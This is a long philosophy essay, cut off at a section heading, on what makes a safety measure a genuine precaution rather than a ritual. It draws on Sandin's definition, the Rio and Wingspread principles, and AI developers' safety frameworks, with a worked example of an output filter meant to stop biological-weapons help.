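# Genuine precaution or ritual: how to judge a safety measure under technological uncertainty

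## What makes an action a precaution

A precaution is an action against a harm that may never come, such as wearing gloves to handle a chemical that could turn out to be toxic. Not everything people do to stay safe is a precaution. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, the philosopher Per Sandin (2004) describes a worker who handles a hazardous chemical and knows its dangers well. Every morning the man dances at the factory gates because he believes that evil spirits live in the chemical and won't harm him if the dance keeps them happy. Sandin denies that the dance is a precaution, and most readers will agree, though it is harder to say what the dance lacks.

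The worker who dances every day to protect himself from a solvent is sincere. He knows the danger is real, and a colleague who puts on gloves has the same aim and may feel no more strongly about it. But the colleague can justify the gloves by citing what chemists know about skin and solvents, while the dancer has only his own conviction. He lacks what Sandin calls "externally good" reasons, meaning reasons that are good by some standard outside the person who acts. That standard may be the state of modern science or the shared understanding of a particular culture, and need not be objective truth. This is presumably why Sandin places the worker in an industrialised country.

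### Sandin's definition

Sandin builds this demand into a definition. An action is precautionary with respect to some undesirable outcome, which Sandin calls x, if and only if it meets three criteria:

1. Intention: the agent performs the action in order to prevent x.
2. Uncertainty: the agent does not think x very probable if the action is left undone.
3. Good reasons: the agent has externally good reasons (a) to think that x might happen, (b) to think that the action will at least help to prevent x, and (c) not to think x certain or highly probable without the action.

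Sandin calls the criteria intentionality, uncertainty and reasonableness. An action is a precautionary measure if and only if it meets all three, and x is its stated harm. The definition includes the stated harm because, on Sandin's account, a precaution is always against something in particular. The same action may do nothing about other harms or make them worse. The dance is a ritual measure, meaning that people perform it as protection without good reasons to think that it protects, whether or not they are sincere.

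The good-reasons criterion requires good reasons for the beliefs that the other two criteria attribute to the agent. Someone who acts in order to prevent a harm must believe that the harm might happen and that the action will help. Parts (a) and (b) require good reasons for those two beliefs, and part (c) requires good reasons for the agent's belief that the harm is not certain to happen. People who take precautions therefore always believe that they are doing so, but this belief is not enough to make an action a precaution.

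The dance meets every condition on this list except (b). The worker intends to protect himself, he has good reasons to think that the chemical might injure him, and nothing in the story makes injury near certain. This matters for judging other measures, because a ritual can be a response to a real danger, and proof of the danger does not support the ritual. Toxicology studies showing that the chemical is harmful, for example, would not strengthen the case for dancing.

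Sandin leaves "might happen" deliberately vague but means something stronger than bare logical possibility. In the uncertainty criterion, the harm is described as "very probable" in the final definition and "certain or highly probable" in an earlier draft in the same paper, but the difference seems to matter little. Part (b) is less settled. Read strictly, it requires reasons to believe that the action will in fact contribute to preventing the harm, which would exclude a measure that its user expects to work only one time in three. Sandin's objection to the dance, however, is that the worker has no good reason to think it will reduce the probability of harm. That looser reading is more useful, since many sensible protections only improve the odds.

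### Precaution, prevention and pessimism

An action can prevent a harm without being a precaution, and it can be a precaution without preventing the harm, although dictionaries treat "precaution" and "prevention" as near synonyms. To prevent something is to make it not happen, which requires no agent. A small bush can prevent a climber from falling off a cliff, but a bush cannot take precautions. People can also prevent a harm without meaning to. Sandin imagines drinking a large glass of Fernet Branca, a bitter liqueur, purely for the taste, and thereby avoiding a stomach infection. The drink prevented the infection but was not a precaution against it, because the drinker did not drink it for that purpose.

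A precaution can also fail to prevent harm. Suppose a householder buys a reliable fire extinguisher, maintains it perfectly and carries out every check, but it fails during a fire and the house burns down. Sandin insists that the householder still took precautions. Likewise, the dancing worker may reach retirement in excellent health, but that would not make the dancing a precaution. Judging a measure therefore requires looking at the reasons people had when they acted, and the result is at most a clue to how good those reasons were.

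Precaution also differs from pessimism, which concerns what people believe, or are inclined to believe, rather than what they do. In Sandin's account, a pessimist tends to rate future states as worse than some norm would, or to think bad ones more likely or good ones less likely. Sandin gives the example of two private pilots, Harry and Sally, who hold identical beliefs about flying. Both think a crash is extremely unlikely and would not be very severe. Harry flies without a parachute, but Sally acquires one. She has taken a precaution without being more pessimistic than Harry. Conversely, someone who no longer cares what happens may expect the worst and do nothing about it.

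Sally takes a parachute without predicting a crash, which is a counterexample to the common complaint that cautious people must secretly be predicting disaster. She may be less bothered than Harry by the cost of a parachute, or more bothered by the small remaining chance of a crash. Her case also helps explain the uncertainty criterion. If she planned to jump out of the plane at 13,000 feet, the same parachute would be jumping equipment rather than a precaution, because without it she would almost certainly die.

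### Why precautionary principles need the definition

Sandin had a practical reason to analyse the word "precaution", because environmental law and policy often use precautionary principles. These are rules by which an uncertain threat can justify or even require protective action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises the idea behind them as "better safe than sorry" and attributes part of its appeal to past failures of regulation. For example, regulators disregarded the possibility that asbestos caused lung disease while there was no scientific proof. By the time such proof arrives, it is often too late to prevent severe damage.

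Two wordings recur throughout the debate. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments agreed on in June 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps against environmental degradation.

The other wording comes from a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in the United States. The 32 participants included scientists, treaty negotiators, scholars and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), is that "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health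 or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. The statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and examines all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

Neither text explains what makes a measure precautionary, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the questions both leave open. A factory owner who is subject to the Wingspread rule and uses a chemical of doubtful safety could hire the dancer to perform on behalf of the whole workforce. The owner would have responded to a threat before there was scientific proof, and could claim to have complied unless "precautionary" already excludes measures that nobody has good reason to think effective. The Rio wording offers a little more protection, since a cost-effective measure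 must presumably have some effect.

More recent proposals only partly solve the problem. In the philosopher Daniel Steel's 2014 version, users specify how serious a threat must be, and how well they must know it, before a "recommended precaution" follows. The same principle must not also count against the precaution, and users must choose the least costly of those that pass. But Steel still assumes that users can recognise a precaution. The economist Alan Randall, writing in 2011, uses the term "remedy" for something that should both protect against a plausible threat and produce new evidence about the threat and how well the remedies work. This requirement is close to Sandin's part (b), and improves on it in one respect, because Randall expects the reasons to get better over time.

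The Rio and Wingspread wordings also differ in whether they require action. Sandin observes that many precautionary principles share a single form, in which some kind of action is mandatory if there is an uncertain threat. Wingspread has this form, which Sandin calls prescriptive. Rio's central sentence only rules out uncertainty as a reason to wait. Sandin calls versions like this argumentative and thinks them undemanding, because arguments from ignorance are generally regarded as fallacies anyway. A government could comply with Rio's sentence and still do nothing if it gave another reason, such as expense.

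Steel sees more in the argumentative reading. If uncertainty must not prevent action, officials need decision methods that work under uncertainty, which counts against some traditional uses of cost-benefit analysis. Even so, an argumentative principle only removes a bad objection to a measure, and someone still has to show that the measure is any good. Prescriptive principles need a definition of precaution more urgently, because people who are required to take precautions must be able to distinguish them from rituals.

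### Safety frameworks for artificial intelligence

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted similarly structured rules. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, counts twelve companies with one in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Many frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky set out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. If a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y ready, and must delay the model if they are not. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. Karnofsky's example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is a set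 of safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. One such commitment took effect in September 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and so required stronger safeguards. Some developers also want to write safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, treats them as an aspiration.

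The language of precaution accompanies these commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers in 2025 could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and they applied heightened safeguards "as a precautionary measure". Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. In Sandin's terms, this kind of doubt bears on parts (a) and (c), the reasons to think a harm is possible but not certain. It is not evidence for part (b), that the safeguards help, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of the frameworks uncertain. The commitments can also change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that in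 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

### The questions to ask of a measure

The same questions apply to a pair of gloves, a ban on a pesticide and a safeguard on an AI model. Their order matters, because we cannot tell whether a measure is meant to prevent a harm, or helps to prevent it, until we have said what the harm is. Expense and side effects come last because Sandin's definition covers only whether an action is a precaution. A genuine precaution may still be too expensive or create a worse danger than the one it guards against.

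1. Which harm does the measure aim to prevent?
2. Do the people responsible take the measure in order to prevent that harm?
3. Do they regard the harm as possible but not near certain, and do they have good reasons for both views?
4. Do they have good reasons to think that the measure makes the harm less likely?
5. What does the measure cost, and what new risks does it bring?

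## First step: state which harm the measure is meant to prevent

A motorcycle helmet protects the rider's head, but a rider whose friends are daredevils and outlaws may lose their respect by wearing one. Sandin uses this case to show why the definition of a precaution has to mention a particular harm. If the definition required only that people act to prevent "something undesirable", it would be unclear whether the rider was taking a precaution, because the helmet makes head injuries less likely but scorn more likely, and both are undesirable. Adding the words "with respect to" solves this, since wearing the helmet is then a precaution with respect to head injuries but not with respect to scorn.

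Calling a measure "precautionary" without saying what it guards against is like calling someone "taller" without saying than whom. Sandin therefore proposes that anyone who calls a course of action precautionary should state explicitly and precisely which undesirable outcome it is meant to prevent. One way to check precision is to ask whether two people who disagree about the measure could still agree on whether the harm had happened.

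A precautionary principle can require different things depending on which harm it is meant to prevent. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) rewrite the Wingspread rule with a blank in place of the thing under threat. Filling the blank with "the environment" produces a different principle from filling it with "human health", and the two can conflict. For example, genetically modified crops might relieve hunger but also do lasting ecological damage. Banning them could be a precaution against that damage and still leave more people hungry.

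### The charge of absolutism

The maxim also helps with the common objection that precautionary principles are absolutist. Sandin illustrates the objection with a rule against any action that might lead to damage. Wearing a bow tie to a party might, through some very complicated chain of causes, end the world, so the rule forbids it. But leaving the bow tie at home might do the same, so the rule forbids that too and gives no guidance. Cass Sunstein's version of the objection, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, targets a principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Regulation carries possible risks of its own, so the principle prohibits both regulating and not regulating.

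*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) reports that the National Association of Swedish Fishermen made the same complaint about a proposed environmental code, arguing that the precautionary principle, applied to fisheries, would rule out all fishing. The paper also describes a hypothetical food additive, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives each consumer a 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of cancer over a 70-year life. A rule against all possible damage would ban the additive, even though the chance of it causing even one cancer would be less than one in a billion if eight billion people ate it all their lives.

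Sandin replies that the objection works against a principle that demands precautions against everything, but that a principle limited to a stated harm need not have this fault. For example, a rule that requires precautions against the collapse of a cod stock may require catch limits, but unlike the rule about bow ties, it doesn't apply to what people wear to a party, and it doesn't forbid a crew to stay in harbour.

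This reply is incomplete, because "the end of the world" is also a definite harm, and the bow tie might still cause it. To exclude the bow tie, we also need a standard for "might". Sandin and colleagues suggest two, which can be combined. One specifies how much evidence of a danger there must be before the principle applies, such as "scientifically supported strong suspicions". The other is a de minimis rule, which sets a cutoff probability below which decision-makers ignore a risk. To apply this rule, they only need to judge whether the probability is below the cutoff, not estimate it.

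Ignoring risks below a cutoff can be reasonable for each local decision but lead to deaths across a whole population, as Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. Suppose that a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A town of 1,000 people should expect a thousandth of a death, and might reasonably ignore the risk. But if 10,000 such towns do the same, ten million people will face the risk, about ten of them can be expected to die, and at least one death is almost certain. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that regulators can't solve this by assessing the whole population at once, because a proper assessment would also have to cover future exposure and other chemicals, which is more than any real regulator can manage.

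The wording of a harm can affect whether people dismiss it as too improbable. Barrington (*Deontological decision theory*, 2022) argues that people who ignore improbable states of the world will act differently depending on how they describe them. An official could divide "a terrorist attack" into thousands of attacks, each on a particular street on a particular day, and dismiss each one as improbable. The statement of the harm should therefore be precise about what counts, but broad enough to include everyone at risk and every variant that would be about as bad.

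A different way to exclude the bow tie is to compare possibilities instead of measuring them. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, discusses arguments that reject an action merely because it can lead to something bad. Such arguments are available against almost any action, so he proposes two tests:

- **Alternative causes:** would a harm at least as bad be just as plausible without the action? The bow tie argument fails here, because the world is no safer if the guest wears an open collar.
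- **Alternative effects:** could the action just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much? Insect-sized flying robots might carry out military attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely.

Hansson accepts some arguments from mere possibility. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. There is no reason to think the pistol is loaded, but "it can be loaded" is still a good reason to stop. Not pulling the trigger carries no comparable danger and sacrifices nothing.

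Naming the harm also does not resolve trade-offs, as Sandin admits. According to *Precautions & nature*, the precautionary principle helps only people who look at a narrow subset of what is at stake, and a single stated harm is narrow. But following the maxim does not require ignoring other harms. Stating one harm makes it easier to notice when others have been left out, and a later step in the procedure covers the new risks that a precaution creates.

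### Five things to write down

Naming the harm is not quite enough to make a measure testable. The same harm can usually come about in several ways, and most measures block only some of them. The claim that a measure is a precaution is easier to check if it has five parts:

1. **The measure:** what exactly do people do?
2. **The harm:** which outcome do they want to prevent, and who would suffer it?
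3. **The route:** by what steps would the harm come about?
4. **The point of action:** at which step does the measure interrupt the route or make the next step less likely?
5. **Without the measure:** what would happen if people left this measure out and kept all their other protections?

The worker who dances at the factory gates would need to mention spirits only when filling in the fourth part. The chemical enters the body through the skin or lungs, and the dance does not block either route.

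Safety engineers use a similar layout. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* describes a chart with an event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In its example, the event is structural damage to a ship from a fire or explosion in its ammunition magazine. Anti-static precautions and regular checks go on the left because they make the event less likely, while magazine sprays, lifeboats and first aid go on the right because they limit its consequences.

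The point at which a measure acts matters because "precautionary measure" can refer to different things. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstinence, prevention, mitigation and amelioration. The navy could decide not to carry ammunition, or it could carry it and prevent sparks, fight a fire once it starts, or repair the damage afterwards. All four could appear under the same heading in a safety plan, but each would need different evidence.

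### Events and their consequences

The distinction between an event and its consequences also affects whether a measure can be a precaution. Under the uncertainty criterion, a measure is a precaution only if the agent does not think the harm highly probable without it. Sandin points out that the harm may be an event or a consequence of one, and that the two can differ greatly in probability. The chance of a harmful consequence is the chance of the event multiplied by the chance that the consequence follows.

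Suppose a river floods in 95 years out of 100, and each flood has a 1 percent chance of drowning someone in the valley. Sandbags laid to keep the water out are not a precaution against flooding in Sandin's sense, because the flood is nearly certain without them. A rescue boat can still be a precaution against drowning, because the yearly chance of a drowning is just under 1 percent. Lifeboats are also a precaution against drowning on a ship that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking on a voyage, even if most passengers would drown if it sank. A measure against a consequence fails to qualify only when the event is probable and the consequence would probably follow from it.

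### A worked example: the weapons filter

Imagine an AI developer that offers a chat model to the public. The developer adds a filter, a second program that reads each answer before the user sees it and blocks answers that would be useful for making biological weapons. The completed form might look like this:

| Part | The developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | A filter checks every answer and blocks those that give practical help with making a biological weapon. |
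| Harm | People without specialist training release a biological weapon and kill more than 1,000 people. |
| Route | Someone wants to carry out an attack but lacks the knowledge. They ask the model, which gives a correct and usable answer. They make the weapon and release it, and people fall ill and die. |
| Point of action | After the model writes the answer and before the user reads it. |
| Without the measure | The model would still refuse many such requests, but some users would get useful answers. Most of them would never attempt an attack, or would fail. A successful attack would be possible but unlikely. |

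The figure of 1,000 deaths is arbitrary, and another developer might choose 100, but any definite figure is better than "large-scale harm" because readers can then tell which attacks count. The entry doesn't cover trained scientists in a state weapons programme, or poison gas attacks, even if the filter happens to block a few answers about poison gas. Someone who stole the model could run it without the filter, so the developer cannot claim that the filter protects against misuse of a stolen model.

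The harm here is deaths from a biological weapon, which are possible but far from certain even if the model gives a dangerous answer. A developer could easily name an earlier event as the harm instead, such as the dangerous answer itself or a user's request for help with weapons. If millions of people use the model, some of them will almost certainly make such requests, and the filter does not prevent this because people can ask whether or not they get an answer.

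The last entry needs as much care as the others. If the blocked instructions were in every university library, the attack might be almost as plausible with the filter as without it. Hansson's test of alternative causes checks for this possibility. The developer therefore has to compare the filtered model with the unfiltered one, assuming that libraries, search engines and other companies' models remain available.

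### Why "we do this for safety" is not enough

The developer could have skipped the form and written "we do this for safety", which is harder to dispute. Turner and Hartzell notice that precautionary principles likewise become more open to decisive objections as their wording becomes more precise, and they suspect that the principles are plausible only because they are vague. A developer that fills in the form risks being shown to be wrong, since a test might reveal that users can easily get around the filter. The vague sentence avoids that risk, but it makes the remaining questions in the procedure impossible to answer.

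One of those questions is whether the developer adopted the filter to prevent the harm. In that sentence, "safety" could mean protecting the public from an attack or protecting the company from lawsuits and bad headlines. The answer to the next question, whether the harm is possible but not near certain, also depends on which harm is meant. A product with millions of users will almost certainly contribute to some harm, but a biological attack that kills 1,000 people is far less certain.

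A vague safety claim makes it especially hard to judge whether the measure works. Suppose the developer reports that the filter also catches 98 percent of insulting answers. A reader who knows only the vague claim might accept this as evidence for the filter, since it improves safety in some sense, but it has no bearing on biological weapons. The filter's drawbacks are just as hard to judge. It will sometimes block a vaccine researcher's legitimate question, and nobody can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing which harm the filter is supposed to make less likely.

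## Second step: ask whether the measure is intended to prevent that harm

A guest brings a fire extinguisher to a fancy dress party as part of his costume. A fire breaks out, and the extinguisher is there to put it out. Sandin denies that bringing it was a precaution, because the guest did not bring it to prevent fires. The guest fails the intention criterion even though, unlike the dancing worker, he has useful equipment.

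### The janitor's extinguisher

Sandin also imagines a janitor who carries a fire extinguisher whenever she is on duty, because her employer requires it. She does this only to keep her job, not to prevent fires. Sandin is inclined to say that she is not taking a precaution against fire, although she may be taking one against unemployment. The employer takes the precaution against fire by ordering her to carry the extinguisher.

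Sandin changes the story so that the janitor doesn't know what she is carrying. She works in a place that could become radioactive, and her employer gives her a device with a Geiger counter that will play a recorded warning to leave if the radiation becomes acutely dangerous. Her employer keeps this secret so as not to worry her. She can't be carrying the device to avoid radiation, since she doesn't know it has anything to do with radiation, and Sandin finds the verdict more obvious in this version.

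Suppose instead that the employer gives the order only to get an insurance discount, but the janitor once saw a colleague badly burned and would carry an extinguisher anyway. Then only the janitor is taking a precaution. Sandin's verdict therefore depends on people's purposes, not on who gives the orders.

The precaution seems to include the janitor's carrying as well as the order, since the building would be no safer if every janitor ignored the order. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2011) describes a similar case in *Massively Shared Agency*. Abel pays Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new. Neither man cares whether the house gets painted. Shapiro argues that they still intentionally paint it together, because each knowingly follows his part of a plan. In the same way, the janitor can carry out part of a precaution without taking one herself. The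 precaution is the whole arrangement, and its purpose comes from whoever set it up and can change it.

Shapiro thinks almost every large undertaking includes people like Baker and Charlie, so it would be unreasonable to expect everyone who works on a safety measure to care about the harm. The same applies to organisations. If a company adopts a safeguard only because the law requires it, the company is in the janitor's position and the legislators are the ones taking the precaution.

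However, indifferent people may not act when something goes wrong. Shapiro imagines that Charlie announces halfway through that he is quitting, and Baker replies that it doesn't matter to him because he will be paid regardless. A janitor whose only duty is to carry an extinguisher has equally little reason to report that it is empty. Baker would behave differently if Abel paid only for a finished house, and the employer could likewise make the janitor responsible for carrying an extinguisher that works.

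### How an organisation can intend something

Sandin's definition applies to individuals. In a footnote, he extends it to groups such as legislatures, but he does not discuss the difficulties of doing so. These difficulties are hard to avoid in practice, because companies and governments take many of the measures we most want to judge.

We hold companies legally and morally responsible for their actions, which seems to presuppose that they really intended them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* raises this as an objection to the view that organisations have no intentions and that we only talk as if they did. What most members intend is also a poor guide to what a group intends. The same article describes politicians who vote for a ban that none of them personally believes in, because their constituents are pressing them. We would judge the group's position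 by the vote, not by the members' private opinions. The majority's intentions are an even worse guide in a large company, where most employees may never have heard of a particular safety measure.

List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that some groups are agents over and above their members. This requires nothing mysterious, and List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) sets out an earlier argument by Pettit that only groups with a procedure for making their judgments fit together can have intentions. His reasons are that nothing can have intentions without being at least minimally rational, and that a group is rational only if it has such a procedure.

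Majority voting is not enough to make a group's judgments fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates this with three colleagues who are deciding whether to take a train from the airport. The same pattern of votes could occur among three directors who are deciding whether to install the weapons filter described in the previous step:

| | Could the model help someone carry out an attack? | Would the filter make an attack less likely? | Is the cost acceptable? | Should we install the filter? |
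|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director thinks all three conditions are necessary and rejects one of them. If they vote on the last question, they will unanimously reject the filter, even though a majority accepts each reason for it. But if they have agreed to let the majority's answers to the first three questions decide, the company will install the filter. The company then has an identifiable purpose, to make an attack less likely, although no director personally favours the filter.

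Critics reply that this does not show that the company has a mind of its own, because the result may only reflect each director's wish to keep the company's decisions consistent. They may be right, but we can apply the intention criterion without settling that question, by asking which reasons the directors accepted through their agreed procedure.

Different parts of an organisation may support the same measure for different reasons. Suppose the safety team proposes the filter to prevent attacks, the marketing team supports it so that it can advertise the safest model on the market, and the board approves it. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela distinguishes a group's operative members, who decide on its behalf, from its other members. Here the directors are the operative members, so their reasons determine what the company intends. If they accepted the safety team's argument, the company intends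 to prevent attacks, whatever the marketing team hopes to gain. If they wanted only the advertising claim, and would have been just as happy with a filter that blocked nothing, the company has not taken a precaution. The safety team may still be taking one, like the janitor who is afraid of fire, to the extent that it can decide how the filter works. If the board had left the whole decision to the safety team, the team's reasons would determine the company's intention.

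English law has traditionally taken a similar approach. The legal scholar Elise Bant explains in *Catching the corporate conscience* that when an offence requires a particular state of mind, courts attribute it to a company only if they find it in someone who represents the company's "directing mind and will", such as a director. This works well enough for small firms, but in a large company the relevant knowledge may be scattered among many employees and never reach the board. Bant therefore proposes looking for a company's intentions in its systems, policies and practices. *Guilty Corporate Minds* (Bant, 2022) compares this to watching someone follow a cake recipe, where we can tell what they intend without reading their mind.

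On this approach, the board's minutes would be only part of the evidence about the filter. We would also want to know who receives reports of dangerous answers it missed, and whether anyone has time to act on them. The company's published principles matter too, but less. Bant warns that glossy policies are misleading about a company's intentions if the company does not put them into practice. The principles might still tell us something about what the company intends, since *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) ties a group's actions to its commitment to particular norms and values.

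When we infer intentions from systems, we can mistake incompetence for bad faith. Someone who leaves the eggs out of a cake still intends to make one, and the dancing worker intends to avoid injury, though we couldn't guess this from his steps. If a measure seems badly suited to its official purpose, we should find out what its designers believed before we conclude that they wanted something else.

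### Mixed motives

Critics of precautionary regulation sometimes accuse regulators of aiming at something other than preventing harm. Sandin's example is a 2000 essay on biotechnology by Miller and Conko, who claim that opponents of technology invented the precautionary principle to justify "banning or over-regulating things they don't like". They also claim that regulators act in their own interest and find "erring on the side of caution" a convenient excuse for excessive regulation. Sandin interprets this as an attack on the intention criterion, because it implies that regulators really want more regulation and, presumably, bigger budgets.

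Sandin replies that people can do one thing for several purposes. An agency might ban a modified crop to protect wild plants and also welcome the extra staff needed to enforce the ban. Sandin adds that regulators may be taking precautions against a smaller budget, but that this is a separate matter because that harm is different from the one they claim to prevent.

This reply is correct, but it makes the criterion easy to satisfy, since almost any regulator can claim that protecting the public was one of its aims. A more informative test is whether that aim made a difference to the decision. If the agency would lift the ban and give up the extra staff once new trials showed that the crop could not harm wild plants, its concern for the plants was genuine. If it found a new justification each time the old one failed, Miller and Conko's suspicion would look reasonable.

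Sometimes either motive would have been enough to produce a ban, and the details of the ban may then be better evidence of the motive than the ban itself. An agency that cared about wild plants might well exempt crops that cannot breed with them, but one that wanted only a bigger budget would have no reason to, because exemptions mean less work for its staff.

A well-founded accusation of self-interest would show that the ban is not a precaution against the stated harm, but the crop might still be dangerous. Sandin concludes only that if a measure is not really precautionary, there may be reason to discuss its legitimacy, or at least how people justify it.

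### Five signs of intention

People can lie about their intentions or misremember them, so it helps to look at what they do. For example, at least five kinds of behaviour would be evidence that the developer of the weapons filter intends it to prevent a biological attack, although each could have another explanation.

How the developer chose the filter can indicate what it was intended to prevent. If the developer tested several filters and picked the one that let through the fewest weapons answers, even though another was better at catching insults, then the stated harm probably guided the choice. But companies can invent reasons afterwards, so test results and emails from before the decision are better evidence than a later press release.

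It is also a good sign if the developer gives something up. The filter slows down every answer and sometimes blocks a vaccine researcher, who may switch to a competitor. A developer that accepts these losses presumably wants something in return, but that could be a good reputation or a government contract rather than a lower risk of attack. A lack of sacrifice proves little, because some sincere precautions, such as fastening a seat belt, take almost no effort.

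A third sign is that someone can stop the project because of a problem with the measure. Suppose the head of safety can block a model's release if the filter fails its tests. This suggests that the company is willing to delay a product for the sake of the filter, unless the chief executive can overrule or dismiss the head of safety. If the head of safety has never blocked a release, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the filter has always passed or whether nobody has dared to block one.

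How the developer responds to failure is often more revealing. When Charlie quits, Baker does nothing, and Shapiro infers from this that Baker was never committed to painting the house. If he had been, he might have painted it himself, told Abel, or tried to persuade Charlie to stay. Suppose a user discovers that the filter doesn't recognise weapons answers in Welsh. A developer that wants to prevent attacks will fix this and probably check other languages too. A developer that only wants to end a week of bad headlines might do the same, so it is worth asking what happened to flaws that users reported privately.

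The last sign is that the measure continues when nobody is watching. Journalists mostly test the public version of a chat model. If the developer also runs the filter on versions that only business customers can use, publicity is probably not the reason. Outsiders can't easily check this without surprise inspections or access to the company's records. A measure can also continue out of habit after people have forgotten what it was for.

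These are signs only of sincerity, and the dancing worker could show most of them. He might get up an hour early to dance, refuse to start work until he has finished, correct any steps he gets wrong, and dance just as carefully when the street is empty.

### Does intention matter if the measure works?

The guests at the fancy dress party have no reason to care why the room had an extinguisher. Similarly, if a filter blocks answers that would help someone build a biological weapon, it doesn't seem to matter whether the developer installed it to prevent an attack or to win a contract. Perhaps we should skip this step and ask only whether the measure works.

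One reply is that intentions help us predict what people will do next. The guest will leave the extinguisher at home next week, when he goes to a party as a pirate. He had no reason to check that it worked, and he might have preferred a lighter plastic copy. A householder who buys an extinguisher in case of fire would not accept a plastic one. The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, as Shapiro summarises it, explains the difference. Someone who intends to achieve something tends to work out the necessary means, reject plans that conflict with it, and not abandon it without good reason. We should therefore expect a developer that intends to prevent attacks to update its filter when users find a way around it, whereas one that only wanted a contract may lose interest once the customer has signed.

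This reply is most convincing for measures that need frequent attention. A filter needs it because users keep trying to get around it and each new model may behave differently. A concrete flood wall needs much less attention, and may hold back a river for decades even if the mayor built it only to win an election.

People also maintain things for reasons other than good intentions. Baker would finish the house if Abel paid him only on completion, although he would still dislike Abel. A customer who tests the filter every month and can cancel the contract may get better maintenance from an indifferent developer than the public gets from a sincere one that has run out of money. Sincerity also doesn't guarantee that people will revise a measure that doesn't work. The dancer, for example, may keep dancing for 30 years without considering gloves.

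Good maintenance records reduce our need to know about intentions. If we can see that a developer has fixed every known flaw within a week for the past three years, we will learn little more by asking about its motives. Intentions matter more when a measure is too new to have a record, or when something happens that no contract or inspection covers.

The intention criterion is therefore more useful for judging whether a measure is likely to last than whether it works now. A measure that fails the criterion is not a precaution, but that alone is no reason to remove it. If the developer installed the filter only to win a contract, the public should want to keep the filter and to know who will maintain it when the contract ends.

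## Third step: ask whether the danger is uncertain and whether it is credible

A safety measure is a precaution only if the danger is more than barely conceivable but not nearly certain. A parachute is a precaution for an aerobatics pilot, who hopes never to open it, but not for a skydiver, who will almost certainly die without one. It would not be a precaution on a bus either, because nobody has a good reason to think a passenger might need it.

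The range between these limits is wide. Sandin gives the example of irradiating vast quantities of mail in case some letters contain anthrax, although the chance that any one letter does is tiny. Another example is a Stone Age hunter keeping out of a cave because there might be a sabre-toothed tiger inside, which may have been quite likely.

### What people believe and what they have reason to believe

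Sandin's definition applies the upper limit twice, to what the agent believes (the uncertainty criterion) and to what the agent has good reason to believe (part (c) of the good-reasons criterion). These usually agree, but not always. A nervous passenger who puts on a parachute because he feels sure that a sound plane is about to crash fails the uncertainty criterion, although he has good evidence that a crash is unlikely. A first-time skydiver who thinks that people usually survive a fall from 13,000 feet, and wears a parachute just in case, fails part (c).

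It seems harsh to deny that the passenger is taking a precaution, since he has only overestimated the danger. Part (c) is the more useful test for judging public measures anyway, because outsiders can check evidence more easily than an official's private estimates. Beliefs still matter if they conflict with what people say in public. Managers who privately think a disaster is almost certain, but call their safeguards precautionary, are misleading the public about the danger even if the safeguards are excellent.

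Sandin allows an agent to be "not certain" in any of the ways that decision theorists distinguish. Under risk, people know the probabilities, as roulette players do. Under uncertainty, they know them only roughly, and under ignorance they know what could happen but have no idea how likely it is. (Some writers use "ignorance" only for cases in which people do not even know what could happen. In that case they cannot state the harm, so they cannot take a precaution against it in Sandin's sense.)

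Ignorance satisfies part (c), because if we have no idea how likely a harm is, we have a good reason not to think it highly probable. But it doesn't satisfy part (a), which requires good reasons to think that the harm might happen. The argument "We know nothing about this substance, so it could be deadly" is therefore not enough to make a measure a precaution.

### Ship paint and late action

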